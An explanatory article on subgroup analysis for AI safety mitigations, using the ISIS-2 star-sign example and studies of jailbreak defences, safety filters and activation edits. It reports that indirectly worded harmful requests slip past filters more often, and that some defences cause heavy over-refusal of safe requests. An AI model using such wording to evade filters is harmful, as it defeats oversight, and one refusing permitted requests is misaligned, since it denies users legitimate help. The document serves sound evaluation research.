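# Finding where an AI safety mitigation helps or harms: subgroup analysis and confirmation on held-out prompts

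## What it means to say that a mitigation helps on some prompts and not others

A safety mitigation is any change intended to make an AI system behave more safely. For a language model, which writes text in reply to a prompt, the change might be an instruction placed before every conversation (a system prompt), a filter that blocks certain answers, extra training, or an edit to the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. Developers often summarize a mitigation's effect with a single figure, such as the fall in the share of unsafe answers across a whole test.

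A figure of that kind is an average, and quite different patterns can produce the same one. A filter might stop most unsafe answers about weapons but none about fraud. An instruction might prevent unsafe answers to blunt requests but cause new ones when the request is framed as fiction. Subgroup analysis looks for such differences by measuring an effect separately in different parts of a population. It has a long history in clinical trials, where the parts are groups of patients, and some of the clearest warnings about it also come from those trials.

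### Testing a mitigation

In the basic test of a mitigation, a researcher collects a set of prompts, records the model's answer to each one with and without the mitigation, and scores every answer. In the simplest scheme, an unsafe answer scores 1 and a safe one scores 0. People can do the scoring, but for thousands of answers researchers usually use a judge, a second language model that labels each answer as safe or unsafe. For each prompt, the researcher then subtracts the score with the mitigation from the score without it. This paired difference is 1 if an unsafe answer became safe, −1 if a safe answer became unsafe, and 0 if the label stayed the same.

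Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) used this design in *SafeStart* to test whether a change meant to speed up models weakens their refusal of harmful requests. The models consist partly of many small subnetworks, called experts, and the change makes them faster by running fewer experts for each piece of text. The researchers gave each model the same 472 requests with and without the change, had a judge label the answers, and counted the flips in both directions. They also reran the original models four times each, with the prompts in a different order. Some labels flipped even though the models were unchanged, and the share of harmful answers moved by as much as 2.75 percentage points.

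An invented test will make the definitions concrete. It has 2,000 prompts in 20 categories of 100 each. A prompt category is a set of prompts picked out by a rule that anyone can apply without seeing the outcomes, such as "asks for medical advice" or "contains computer code". Without the mitigation the model answers 30% of the prompts unsafely; with it, 25%. The four possible combinations look like this:

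| | Safe with the mitigation | Unsafe with the mitigation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe without it | 240 (improved) | 360 | 600 |
| Safe without it | 1,260 | 140 (got worse) | 1,400 |
| Total | 1,500 | 500 | 2,000 |

Results improved on 12% of prompts and got worse on 7%, and the difference is the 5-point fall. The average effect is the mean paired difference over all prompts in a stated population, here 5 points. A category effect is the same mean within one category.

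The 7% that got worse do not by themselves show that the mitigation harms any particular kind of prompt. Some of those flips would have happened in a plain rerun, and the flips that the mitigation did cause could be spread evenly across categories or concentrated in a few. Every category might have 12 prompts that improved and 7 that got worse, for an effect of 5 points in each. Or 18 categories might have 12 that improved and 4 that got worse, for an effect of 8 points, while the other two have 12 that improved and 34 that got worse, for an effect of −22 points. Both arrangements add up to the table above. If the differences between categories in the second arrangement persisted beyond this one test, they would be heterogeneity, which means real variation in the effect between categories beyond what sampling noise produces. Anyone deciding where to use the mitigation would want to know which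 arrangement is closer to the truth.

### How far chance can move a result

The result has sampling noise because the 2,000 prompts are a sample of the much larger number that people might send. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random draw from an unseen larger population and calculates error bars on that basis. A fresh draw would give a slightly different result, and the standard error is the typical size of that variation. For a mean paired difference, it is estimated as the standard deviation of the differences, a measure of their spread, divided by the square root of the number of prompts. In the invented test, the standard deviation is √(0.12 + 0.07 − 0.05²), or about 0.433, so the standard error for all 2,000 prompts is 0.97 points.

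A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, in this case from 3.1 to 6.9 points. The 95% means that, over many repetitions, about 95 in 100 intervals built this way would contain the true average effect. Pairing reduced the standard error, which would have been about 1.4 points if the researcher had used one set of 2,000 prompts without the mitigation and a different set with it.

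A p-value is the probability that a test would give a result at least as far from zero as the one observed if the mitigation had no effect. For paired yes-or-no scores, it can be calculated as if tossing a coin. The label changed on 380 prompts, and if the mitigation had no effect, each change was equally likely to go either way. A fair coin tossed 380 times splits at least as unevenly as 240 to 140 less than once in a million attempts, so the p-value is below one in a million, small enough to rule out luck as a plausible explanation. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. People often misread a p-value as the probability that the mitigation has no effect.

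Such precautions are still uncommon in tests of language models. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, criticizes much of the literature for reporting scores without error bars, even though the same model's score can change between two tests by more than the published gap between two models.

The same calculation for a single category of 100 prompts gives a standard error of 4.3 points, compared with 0.97 for the whole test. If the category had the same proportions as the whole test, with 12 prompts that improved and 7 that got worse, its interval would run from −3.5 to 13.5 points and its p-value would be about 0.36. That result alone would not be good evidence that the mitigation works, even though the mitigation plainly works on the whole set.

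Suppose the researcher now sorts the 20 categories by observed effect. In the top category, 16 prompts improved and 3 got worse, an effect of 13 points with a p-value of 0.004. In the bottom category, 8 improved and 11 got worse, an effect of −3 points. These results don't establish that the mitigation is especially good for the first kind of prompt or backfires on the second. If the true effect were 5 points in every category, chance alone would typically put the best of 20 near 13 and the worst near −3. The p-value of 0.004 would be valid if the researcher had picked the top category before the test, but the researcher picked it because it ranked first. The bottom category's interval runs from −11.5 to 5.5 points, which includes the average effect of the whole test. At this stage, the researcher can only report the counts for these two categories and say that they are a reason to look again.

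### Aspirin and the star signs

The best-known demonstration of this trap comes from ISIS-2 (the Second International Study of Infarct Survival), a trial that enrolled 17,187 patients with a suspected heart attack. Half of them, chosen at random, took aspirin daily for a month, and the rest took a placebo. *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988) reported 804 deaths from vascular causes within five weeks among the 8,587 patients on aspirin (9.4%), against 1,016 among the 8,600 on placebo (11.8%). Aspirin cut the odds of such a death by 23% (95% confidence interval 15% to 30%).

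The investigators then divided the patients by astrological sign. For people born under Gemini or Libra, aspirin appeared to raise the odds of death by 9% (standard error 13), with 150 deaths on aspirin and 147 without it. For the other ten signs, it appeared to lower the odds by 28% (standard error 5), with 654 deaths on aspirin and 869 without it. Nobody involved thought that astrological sign changes the effect of aspirin. Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, explains that the analysts calculated the effect in each of the 12 signs, picked the signs in which aspirin seemed least promising, and combined them. Among patients born under Capricorn, aspirin seemed to halve the death rate.

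*Three examples, one hypothetical and two real, of apparent "interactions"*, a table from the Clinical Trial Service Unit in Oxford, includes a similar result from the earlier ISIS-1 trial of atenolol, another heart drug. In the first day or so of treatment, atenolol seemed to cut deaths by 71% among patients born under Leo. The average cut for the other 11 signs was 24%, and none of them showed a significant benefit on its own. Over the first week, only patients born under Scorpio showed a significant benefit. If being born under Leo really made the drug work better, the benefit would be very unlikely to shift to Scorpio within a week.

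Doctors choose subgroups for medical reasons, unlike star signs, but a plausible reason only makes a chance result easier to believe. It doesn't make the result less likely to be due to chance. In ISIS-2, aspirin also appeared not to work in patients with diabetes or in those who had had a previous heart attack. The variation in these two analyses was about as large as the variation between star signs, and the investigators found no support for either result in other evidence.

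Star signs are a usable rule for sorting patients, because a date of birth is on record before treatment starts and anyone can sort by it. The problem, which the analysts created deliberately, was that they chose Gemini and Libra post hoc, meaning after they had seen the outcomes. A prespecified analysis is chosen beforehand. *An approach to addressing subpopulation considerations in systematic reviews*, which describes the practice of reviewers who support the US Preventive Services Task Force, says that researchers should plan and document such an analysis before they examine the data, and ideally predict the direction of the difference. ISIS-2 also tested streptokinase, a drug that dissolves clots, and its protocol prespecified an analysis by the time since the pain began. The drug lowered the odds of death by 35% in patients who entered the trial within 4 hours, 16% at 5 to 12 hours and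 21% at 13 to 24 hours. Peto would take a single prespecified comparison of this sort somewhat more seriously than others, but he warns that a protocol listing several can still produce seriously wrong answers. Potraghloo and colleagues made the same distinction in their language-model study. They fixed a list of 21 main tests, corrected for their number, and labelled most of the remaining analyses exploratory.

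Effects may still differ between people. Peto points out that ordinary subgroup analyses can also miss real and important differences because they have too little statistical power. He and the ISIS-2 Collaborative Group advise giving the overall result more weight than the result in any one subgroup. This advice rests partly on the medical presumption that a treatment which helps overall probably helps most kinds of patient to some degree, once doctors have excluded those with a clear reason not to take it. That presumption needs separate justification when the treatment is a change to a language model.

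### How prompts differ from patients

Each patient in ISIS-2 took either aspirin or placebo tablets. Nobody can find out whether the same patient would have lived or died on the other tablets, so the trial could only compare death rates between groups. But a researcher can give a model the same prompt many times, with and without the mitigation, because every run can start from the same state. Wang (2025) draws this contrast in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, noting that medical treatments "cannot be undone".

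Repetition matters because a model's answers vary. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times each on four small models, changing the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received different labels in different runs. A single pair of answers is therefore unreliable evidence about any one prompt, and averaging over repeated answers makes the evidence more reliable. Wang shows that on a test of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem can detect a difference between two models of about 11 points or more. Pairing and averaging can lower that minimum to between 2 and 4 points.

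Repeating each prompt removes the noise in the answers but not the noise that comes from which prompts happened to be in the test. In a worked example by Miller, repeated answers remove at most two thirds of the variance (the square of the standard error). Running a category's 100 prompts a thousand times would tell a researcher a lot about those 100 prompts but less about the category as a whole.

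The remedy for that is more prompts, which are also easier to get than more patients. *From concepts, theory, and evidence of heterogeneity of treatment effects* explains that most clinical trials have only enough patients to detect an effect in the trial population as a whole. ISIS-2 took almost three years to recruit its patients, while Larsen, working alone, collected 70,080 answers. Reducing the standard error for one category of the invented test from 4.3 points to 1 would take about 1,900 prompts in that category, a modest amount of writing and computing. Researchers can also set prompts aside before the search begins, or write new ones afterwards, and check a surprising category on those.

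The other difficulties remain even when prompts are easy to obtain. Selecting striking subgroups can mislead with prompts just as it did with star signs, and possibly more, because a researcher can easily sort prompts by topic, length, language, tone and many other features. Larsen sorted his prompts into 12 kinds of harm after the fact, by searching their text for keywords, and found requests about copyright far less stable than the rest. He presents his search for what predicts instability as a source of hypotheses, not as confirmation.

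Prompts also come in families. A test set may contain ten rewordings of one request, or one trick phrase wrapped around fifty requests. If the model responds to the members of a family alike, they carry much less information than the same number of unrelated prompts. When Miller allowed for questions that share a passage in a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error tripled. For the same reason, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions together with all their paraphrases. If a category's 100 prompts were ten wordings each of ten requests, and all ten wordings of a request always gave the same result, the category would hold only 10 independent observations, and its standard error would be nearly 14 points instead of 4.3.

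The scores themselves can also be wrong. In ISIS-2 the main outcome was death from a vascular cause, and although someone had to classify the cause, there was little doubt about who had died. Whether an answer is unsafe is often a matter of judgement. When Larsen had two judge models label the same answers from one small model, 32% of prompts changed between runs under one judge's labels and 27% under the other's. If a judge makes more mistakes on some kinds of prompt, or on answers written under the mitigation, those mistakes can look like a category effect, and collecting more prompts will only measure the error more precisely.

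## Why one mitigation can help on some prompts and harm on others

Researchers have measured several factors that should make a mitigation's effect differ between kinds of prompt, and some of these can make the same mitigation help on one kind and harm on another.

### Room to improve

The simplest reason a mitigation's effect varies is that some categories have more unsafe answers to prevent. A mitigation can only improve an answer that would otherwise have been unsafe, so its benefit in a category can't exceed the share of answers that are unsafe without it. Suppose a model answers 40% of fraud prompts unsafely but only 4% of weapons prompts. A perfect mitigation would lower the unsafe rate by 40 percentage points on fraud and 4 on weapons. One that prevented half of the unsafe answers in each category would lower it by 20 points on fraud and 2 on weapons. The second mitigation's proportional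 effect is the same in both categories, but its effect in percentage points is ten times as large on fraud. Anyone who claims that an effect differs between categories therefore has to say which scale they mean.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show the same limit across models in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*. They tested 11 defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training, on six models that anyone can download and run. In one test they gave each model the unsafe requests from XSTest, a public test set, and recorded the percentage it failed to refuse. Two defences that show the pattern well are Self-Defend, which makes the model scrutinize a request before answering it, and Self-Paraphrase, which rewords the request first.

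| Model | No defence | Self-Defend | Self-Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 18.1% | 8.5% | 24.1% |
| Gemma | 11.1% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Llama | 7.5% | 1.5% | 31.5% |
| Mistral | 28.0% | 1.0% | 31.2% |
| Phi | 31.5% | 2.0% | 30.2% |
| Qwen | 15.0% | 0.5% | 19.1% |

Self-Defend lowered Phi's rate by 29.5 points and Llama's by only 6, although it brought both to 2% or less. Llama's rate started low, so it had little room to fall but a lot of room to rise. Self-Paraphrase raised it by 24 points and lowered Phi's by about one, which left the two models with similar rates. The six models differ in many ways besides their starting rates, so the table illustrates how a low starting rate limits improvement but doesn't isolate that effect. The same limit applies within a single model to prompt categories that start with low rates.

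### Filters that repeat the model's own refusals

A filter that screens requests can improve safety less than its detection rate suggests, because blocking a request changes nothing if the model would have refused it anyway. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 647 harmful requests from three public test sets. Karne worded each request indirectly, plainly and bluntly without changing what it asked for, sent every version to Gemma-4-31B-IT eight times, and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. Several filters then screened the same requests, each set to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts.

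The results for one filter, WildGuard, look like this. Multiplying the reported rates by the counts gives the last column.

| Wording | Requests the model answered | Share of all 647 that the filter flagged | Answered requests that the filter flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 340 | 54% | about 160 |
| Plain | 71 | 88% | about 52 |
| Blunt | 12 | 99% | 9 |

The filter seems almost perfect on blunt requests, but it could have prevented unsafe answers to only 9 of 647, an effect of at most 1.4 points. It missed nearly half of the indirect requests, but there it could have prevented unsafe answers to about a quarter of the whole set. A developer who compared detection rates would wrongly conclude that the filter helps more on blunt requests than on indirect ones.

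All four text filters in the main comparison flagged a larger share of the requests the model refused than of those it answered. When requests were worded indirectly, the gap was smallest for gpt-oss-safeguard, which flagged 63% of refused requests and 55% of answered ones, a ratio of 1.1. It was largest for Llama Guard 3, which flagged 26% and 4%, respectively, a ratio of 6.4.

There is another possible explanation for these ratios. The model might answer the milder kinds of request while the filters flag the more serious kinds, in which case wording would have little to do with it. To check, Karne split the indirect requests by type of harm and pooled the four filters:

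| Harm category | Requests | Answered by the model | Flag rate on refused requests divided by flag rate on answered ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment | 130 | 50% | 1.78 |
| Violence, weapons | 122 | 52% | 1.84 |
| Fraud, non-violent crime | 121 | 69% | 1.27 |
| Illegal goods, drugs | 91 | 42% | 1.27 |
| Misinformation | 79 | 51% | 1.88 |
| Sexual content | 46 | 37% | 1.54 |
| Cyber | 37 | 57% | 1.18 |
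| Other | 21 | 57% | 1.13 |

The pooled ratio is above 1 in every category, so the mix of harms does not explain the overall result. Of the 32 ratios for single filters, 4 are below 1. Three of those are in the two smallest categories, and the fourth is 0.97. WildGuard's ratio of 0.67 in the "other" category is based on about 9 refused requests and 12 answered ones. The table also doesn't show that filters are more redundant for misinformation than for cyber requests, because the cyber figure comes from only 37 requests and a few different labels would change it considerably.

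### Safe requests that look harmful

A mitigation can also do harm on safe prompts by causing over-refusal, which means refusing requests that are safe to answer. For example, a defence that reacts to violent words may block "How do I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a computer program.

XSTest includes safe requests of this kind alongside unsafe ones. Zhang and colleagues compared the safe requests with ordinary user messages from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. The table shows the percentage of safe requests that each model refused outright, with ordinary messages first and look-alikes second. Self-Exam makes the model check its answer before releasing it. The perplexity filter blocks text that a language model rates as an improbable sequence of words.

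| Model | No defence | Self-Exam | Self-Defend | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1.6 / 6.8 | 3.2 / 13.2 | 29.9 / 21.6 | 43.7 / 20.4 |
| Gemma | 2.8 / 6.4 | 5.1 / 8.0 | 14.6 / 53.2 | 44.5 / 16.8 |
| Llama | 1.6 / 4.8 | 5.1 / 19.2 | 4.4 / 17.2 | 42.9 / 18.0 |
| Mistral | 2.0 / 0.4 | 3.5 / 4.8 | 67.7 / 80.8 | 43.3 / 11.6 |
| Phi | 2.8 / 0.8 | 5.9 / 10.0 | 6.7 / 34.4 | 44.9 / 14.0 |
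| Qwen | 1.6 / 8.0 | 3.2 / 21.6 | 36.6 / 52.4 | 43.3 / 18.4 |

With Self-Exam, all six models refused look-alikes more often than ordinary messages. Self-Exam raised Qwen's refusal rate by less than 2 points on ordinary messages and nearly 14 on look-alikes. With Self-Defend, five models did the same, while DeepSeek did the opposite. The pattern was clearest in Gemma, where refusals rose by about 12 points on ordinary messages and 47 on look-alikes.

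In every model, the perplexity filter led to more refusals of ordinary messages (43% to 45%) than of look-alikes (12% to 20%), so the paper's summary that over-refusal is consistently worse on XSTest does not hold for this defence. A perplexity filter flags improbable text, and a violent word does not make a well-formed sentence improbable. Which safe prompts are wrongly refused depends on what the mitigation responds to, so a test set built around one kind of mistake can entirely miss another. Testing the perplexity filter only on look-alikes would have shown less than half the refusal rate found on ordinary messages.

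### Edits that spread to other behaviours

Some mitigations change the model's activations directly and are meant to alter only one behaviour. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, tested whether this is possible for refusals. They assembled 100 requests in each of five categories: harmful, copyright, sexual, deceptive or malicious, and against policy. They gave a model each request once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to refuse, and recorded how the activations differed. For each category, they found the two directions along which those differences varied most. They then removed the part of the activations along one category's directions and measured the effects in all five.

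Their measure is the logarithm of the probability that the model writes "REFUSE" minus the logarithm of the probability that it writes "COMPLY". A shift of 4 on this scale changes the odds between the two words by a factor of about 55. The average sizes of the shifts were:

| Model | Shift in the edited category | Average shift in the other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.06 | 3.71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.03 | 4.73 |
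| Mistral-7B | 3.11 | 2.99 |

The edits shifted the other categories almost as much as the one they targeted. Removing randomly chosen directions instead produced shifts 147 to 319 times smaller, so the effect on other categories is not just a result of deleting any part of the activations.

The effects also spread unevenly between categories. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the directions for deceptive requests strongly affected sexual and harmful requests, but removing the directions for sexual or harmful requests had little effect on deceptive ones. Sharma and colleagues relate this to how much the directions of two categories overlap and how closely the edited directions line up with those that track the model's decision to refuse. Overlap alone predicted little, and large effects occurred mainly when both were high.

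These results come from about 20 test requests per category, all written by other language models, and from the choice between two words. They do not show how many unsafe answers each edit would cause, but they are a good reason to measure every category after an edit, including those it was not meant to affect.

### Counting unsafe answers and refusals together

An activation edit meant for harmful requests can also affect safe ones. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) studied prompts that surround a harmful request with a persona, a fictional or professional scenario, and instructions for the answer. They wrote a benign counterpart to each harmful request, with the same topic and form but no harmful goal. To undo the scenario's influence, they shifted the activations just before the answer began towards their average value without the scenario.

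In prompts without a persona, the edit lowered compliance with harmful requests by 54.5 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 71.7 points in Gemma-2-9B. But shifting the activations also raised refusals of benign requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. The edit seems to have made Gemma, at least, refuse almost regardless of what the user wanted. Chowdhury and colleagues note that nobody independently validated the benign counterparts. They found one that was still harmful and another that was garbled, but leaving both out changed none of the edits' results by more than a point.

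A model that refuses everything gives no unsafe answers, so a fall in unsafe answers doesn't show whether a mitigation helps the model distinguish unsafe requests or just makes it refuse more often. On Mistral, Self-Defend cut the share of unsafe requests that the model failed to refuse from 28% to 1%, but raised refusals of ordinary messages from 2% to 67.7%. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 messages were unsafe requests like those in XSTest and the other 980 were ordinary. At these rates, Self-Defend would prevent about 5 unsafe answers and add about 640 needless refusals. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the 5 answers would be, and a developer needs both numbers to decide. The same is true within a category, where a filter might block more of the dangerous medical requests but also turn away most of the patients.

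### A training change with gains in nearly every category

A mitigation can help on some kinds of prompts without harming others. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports gains almost across the board from a new form of safety training at OpenAI. OpenAI's earlier training taught a model either to comply or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. The new method rewards the answer itself, multiplying its helpfulness by its safety, each scored from 0 to 1, so a seriously unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is. A model can still earn a reward on a risky request by giving general information or suggesting a safe alternative.

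The researchers took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and collected four answers to each from every model. They sorted the prompts into four harm categories and three kinds of intent: benign, malicious, and dual-use (requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose). They ran a controlled comparison between two models that differed only in their safety training, and also compared two released models, o3, which had the old training, and GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new.

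In the controlled pair, the new training improved or maintained safety in most categories. The largest gains were on dual-use prompts about illicit activity and on malicious prompts about hate. The one small loss was on malicious prompts about illicit activity, and the researchers think the extra failures were probably mild. Of the two released models, GPT-5 Thinking was safer in every category and for every kind of intent, scoring 9 points higher overall on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. Its safe answers were also more helpful.

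Only the controlled pair can show that the training caused the difference. GPT-5 Thinking and o3 also differ in design, training data and general ability, any of which could have made GPT-5 Thinking safer. Because all four models had some safety training, neither comparison shows the new method's effect relative to no safety training.

The categories are also broad. Two thirds of the prompts fall under "illicit", which covers everything from minor wrongdoing to cybercrime and biological weapons, so gains on the other topics could mask a loss on one. The other categories are much smaller. Erotic content has about 850 prompts, divided among three kinds of intent, and few of them can be dual-use because most dual-use prompts are illicit. Yuan and colleagues averaged helpfulness scores only over answers labelled safe, so each model's score covers a somewhat different set of prompts.

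In the controlled pair, human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of answers to illicit prompts safe under the new training and 87% under the old. They did not review answers to other kinds of prompts. The study is good evidence that a mitigation can avoid large losses in broad categories, but it cannot rule out losses in narrower ones.

### When a sample leaves categories out

If the effect differs between categories, the average depends on which categories are in the sample. In the invented test of 2,000 prompts, one possible arrangement had 18 categories with an effect of 8 points and two with an effect of −22, for a true average of 5. A researcher who sampled only the last two categories would report a loss of 22 points, and one who missed them would report a gain of 8 points.

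Something similar nearly happened to Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Blind, Not Weak*, which studies attacks that disguise a harmful request, for example by encoding it or drawing it inside an image. Their defence transcribes and decodes the request so that a filter can read it. To measure over-refusal, they took the first hundred prompts from OR-Bench-Hard, a set of safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. The file was sorted by category, so those hundred covered only two of its ten categories.

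The researchers repeated the measurement with 30 prompts from each category. With no defence in place, over-refusal barely changed in one model, from 26% to 25.8%, and rose from 53% to 59.8% in the other. Chance could explain that rise, because the first sample had only a hundred prompts. Every comparison between defences kept its direction in the second sample, which confirmed that the narrow first sample had not misled the researchers about which defences caused more refusals.

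The researchers also nearly got the repeat wrong, because in their first attempt they accidentally left the text of each request beside its image. A filter that reads only text blocked 74% of the benign images when the text was present and none when it was removed. The leftover text had caused a difference that seemed to come from the new sample.

### Explanations before and after the result

A difference between categories is more believable when a known cause predicts it, because it was already more likely to be real before anyone ran the test. Suppose half of the differences predicted from a well-understood cause are real, but only one in 50 differences between arbitrary categories is. Suppose also that a test detects 80% of real differences and gives a false positive for 5% of the rest. After the same positive result, the predicted difference has a 94% chance of being real (0.40 out of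 0.425), and the arbitrary one has a 25% chance (0.016 out of 0.065).

An explanation of why a mitigation helps more on some prompts than on others should make a prediction that could turn out to be false. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang and colleagues argued that transcribing an image helps a filter mainly by giving it access to content it could not read before. If so, a filter that already reads images should gain much less. For the one such filter they tested, transcription raised the share of attacks blocked by 17 points, compared with 69 to 84 points for the four filters that read only text. The benefit of decoding the transcript, rather than just rewording it, should not depend on whether a filter can read images, and it was 25 to 27 points for all five filters.

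Researchers can also change the suspected cause directly. Karne suspected that filters treat blunt wording itself as a sign of harm. He calculated the average difference in one filter's activations between indirect and blunt requests, then added that difference to its activations while it read indirect requests that the model had answered. The share it flagged rose from 26% to 100%, with the text unchanged. A random change of the same size had no effect. Karne regards this as support for the explanation but not proof, because he tested only one filter and one kind of edit.

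An explanation invented after the result has not been tested this way. If requests for medical advice showed the largest gain, a researcher could argue that medical risks are well documented and easy for a model to recognize. If they showed the worst result, the same researcher could argue that medical questions are full of alarming words. Because the researcher could explain either result, having an explanation is not evidence for the result, as with the medical subgroups in ISIS-2.

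The perplexity filter refuses some ordinary messages, perhaps because real users make typing errors, leave sentences unfinished and paste in odd fragments, all of which can make text look improbable, whereas the look-alike requests are tidy sentences written for a test. This explanation may well be right, but it is a guess made after seeing the table. If it is right, correcting the spelling and formatting of the same messages should sharply reduce the refusals, which a researcher could test in an afternoon.

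## Estimating the effect within a prompt category

### From labels to a standard error

The effect in a category is the mean of its paired differences. The standard error is the standard deviation of those differences divided by √n, where n is the number of prompts. With yes-or-no labels, the square of a difference is 1 if the label changed and 0 if it did not, so the variance is the share of prompts whose label changed minus the square of the mean difference. In the invented test of 2,000 prompts, the variance is 0.19 − 0.05² = 0.1875, which gives the earlier standard errors of 4.3 points for a category of 100 and about 1 point for the whole test.

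Estimates for categories of the same size can differ in precision, because the standard error depends on how many labels changed. In a category of 100 prompts where 12 improved and 34 got worse, the standard error is 6.4 points. If none of the 100 labels had changed, the formula would give a standard error of zero. That is too small, because the true share of prompts that would change could still be as high as 3%.

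Pairing helps because the same prompts tend to be difficult in both conditions. Miller shows that it lowers the variance of the difference between scores by twice the covariance, a measure of how strongly the two sets of scores move together. In the invented test, the variances of the separate scores are 0.21 and 0.1875, which add up to 0.3975. If the scores were unrelated, 7.5% of prompts would get an unsafe answer in both conditions. In fact 18% do, so the covariance is 0.18 minus 0.075, or 0.105. Subtracting it twice from 0.3975 leaves 0.1875. An unpaired test would need about twice as many prompts in each condition for the same precision.

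### McNemar's test

The coin-toss calculation used earlier for the invented test is the exact form of McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no data. If b prompts improved and c got worse, a quick approximation uses the statistic (b − c)² / (b + c), where a value above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. The invented test as a whole gives 100²/380, or 26.3, and a category with 12 improved and 7 worse gives 5²/19, or 1.3.

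Prompts whose label stayed the same don't affect the p-value, so 12 improvements and 7 losses give the same p-value in a category of 100 prompts as in one of 10,000, although the effect is 5 percentage points in the first and 0.05 in the second. A report should therefore give the effect and its interval alongside the p-value.

The approximation is poor when few labels changed, and the exact test can't reach significance at the 0.05 level with fewer than six changed labels, however well the mitigation works. If five labels changed and all five improved, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. If six changed and all six improved, it is 0.031. At the 19% rate of change in the invented test, a category needs about 32 prompts for the expected number of changes to reach six.

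### Several answers to each prompt

Because a model's answers vary between runs, a researcher may collect K answers to each prompt in each condition. Miller gives the variance of the mean difference as

(ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) / n

where ω² is the variance of the true difference from prompt to prompt, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the average variances of repeated answers to the same prompt without and with the mitigation. Repetition shrinks the σ terms but leaves ω² alone. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer to ten lowers the smallest difference that the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

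If half of the variance in the invented test came from differences between answers to the same prompt, collecting ten answers per prompt would lower a category's standard error from 4.3 points to 3.2. Collecting more answers per prompt could not bring it below 3.1.

The researcher has to average the ten scores for each prompt before taking the difference, so that the category still counts as 100 observations. Treating the answers as 1,000 separate observations would give a standard error of 1.4 points, less than half the correct figure. McNemar's test no longer applies, because the averaged differences can be fractions such as 0.3 or −0.1, but the mean and standard error are calculated as before.

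Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the variation, though this may take less computation than repeating the questions. He imagines true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At zero temperature, the model would always get each question right or always get it wrong, and the variance between questions would triple from 1/12 to 1/4. That equals the total variance of a single answer at the normal temperature, so the total would not fall, and repeating the questions could no longer reduce it. The result would also describe the model at a setting its users may never see.

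### Prompts that share a template

The standard error above assumes that the prompts are independent. Prompts that share a template may have similar paired differences, and Miller's clustered formula allows for this. For each template, the researcher subtracts the category's mean difference from every paired difference and adds up the results. To get the clustered standard error, the researcher squares each template's total, adds the squares, takes the square root of the sum, and divides by the number of prompts.

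Suppose a category of 100 prompts consists of ten templates with ten prompts each, and again 12 prompts improved and 7 got worse. Eight of the improvements came from one template and four from another, while all seven losses came from a third. After subtracting the mean change of 0.05 per prompt, the totals for these three templates are 7.5, 3.5 and −7.5, and the other seven templates have −0.5 each. The squares of all ten totals add up to 126.5. Taking the square root and dividing by 100 gives a standard error of 11.2 percentage points instead of 4.3. Even that figure is rough with only ten templates, and adding templates would help more than adding prompts from the same ones.

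Errors of this size seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, so the correct ones are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. The *evalci* library implements remedies, including clustered standard errors, that are all decades old.

Miller's formulas compare two conditions, but a developer may want to compare several system prompts at once. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the approach with a single statistical model that treats each score as the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the system tested, an effect of the cluster, an effect of the individual question, and noise. The paper applies it to six small language models that answered the same 1,497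 questions in 14 subjects. When the statistical model included an effect for subject but not for individual question, the standard error of a difference between two language models was 1.57 points, about the same as in an unpaired comparison. Adding the question effect lowered it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from a paired comparison.

This model can't describe a mitigation that works better on some templates than on others. Its cluster effect raises or lowers every system's score equally, so it cancels when a researcher subtracts one system's score from another's. If prompts from one template also respond similarly to the mitigation, their paired differences remain correlated, and the model omits this correlation. A researcher can account for it by adding a separate effect for each combination of system and template, or by using Miller's clustered formula for the differences.

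### Comparing one category with another

Comparing a mitigation's effects in two categories requires testing the difference between them. Researchers often test each category separately instead and conclude that the mitigation works only in the one with a significant result. In the invented test, the effect was 13 points in the top category (p = 0.004) and 5 points in a typical category (p = 0.36), a difference of 8 points. Because the categories contain different prompts, the standard error of that difference is √(4.2² + 4.3²), or 6.0 points. The difference is only 1.3 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.18), so it could easily be due to chance.

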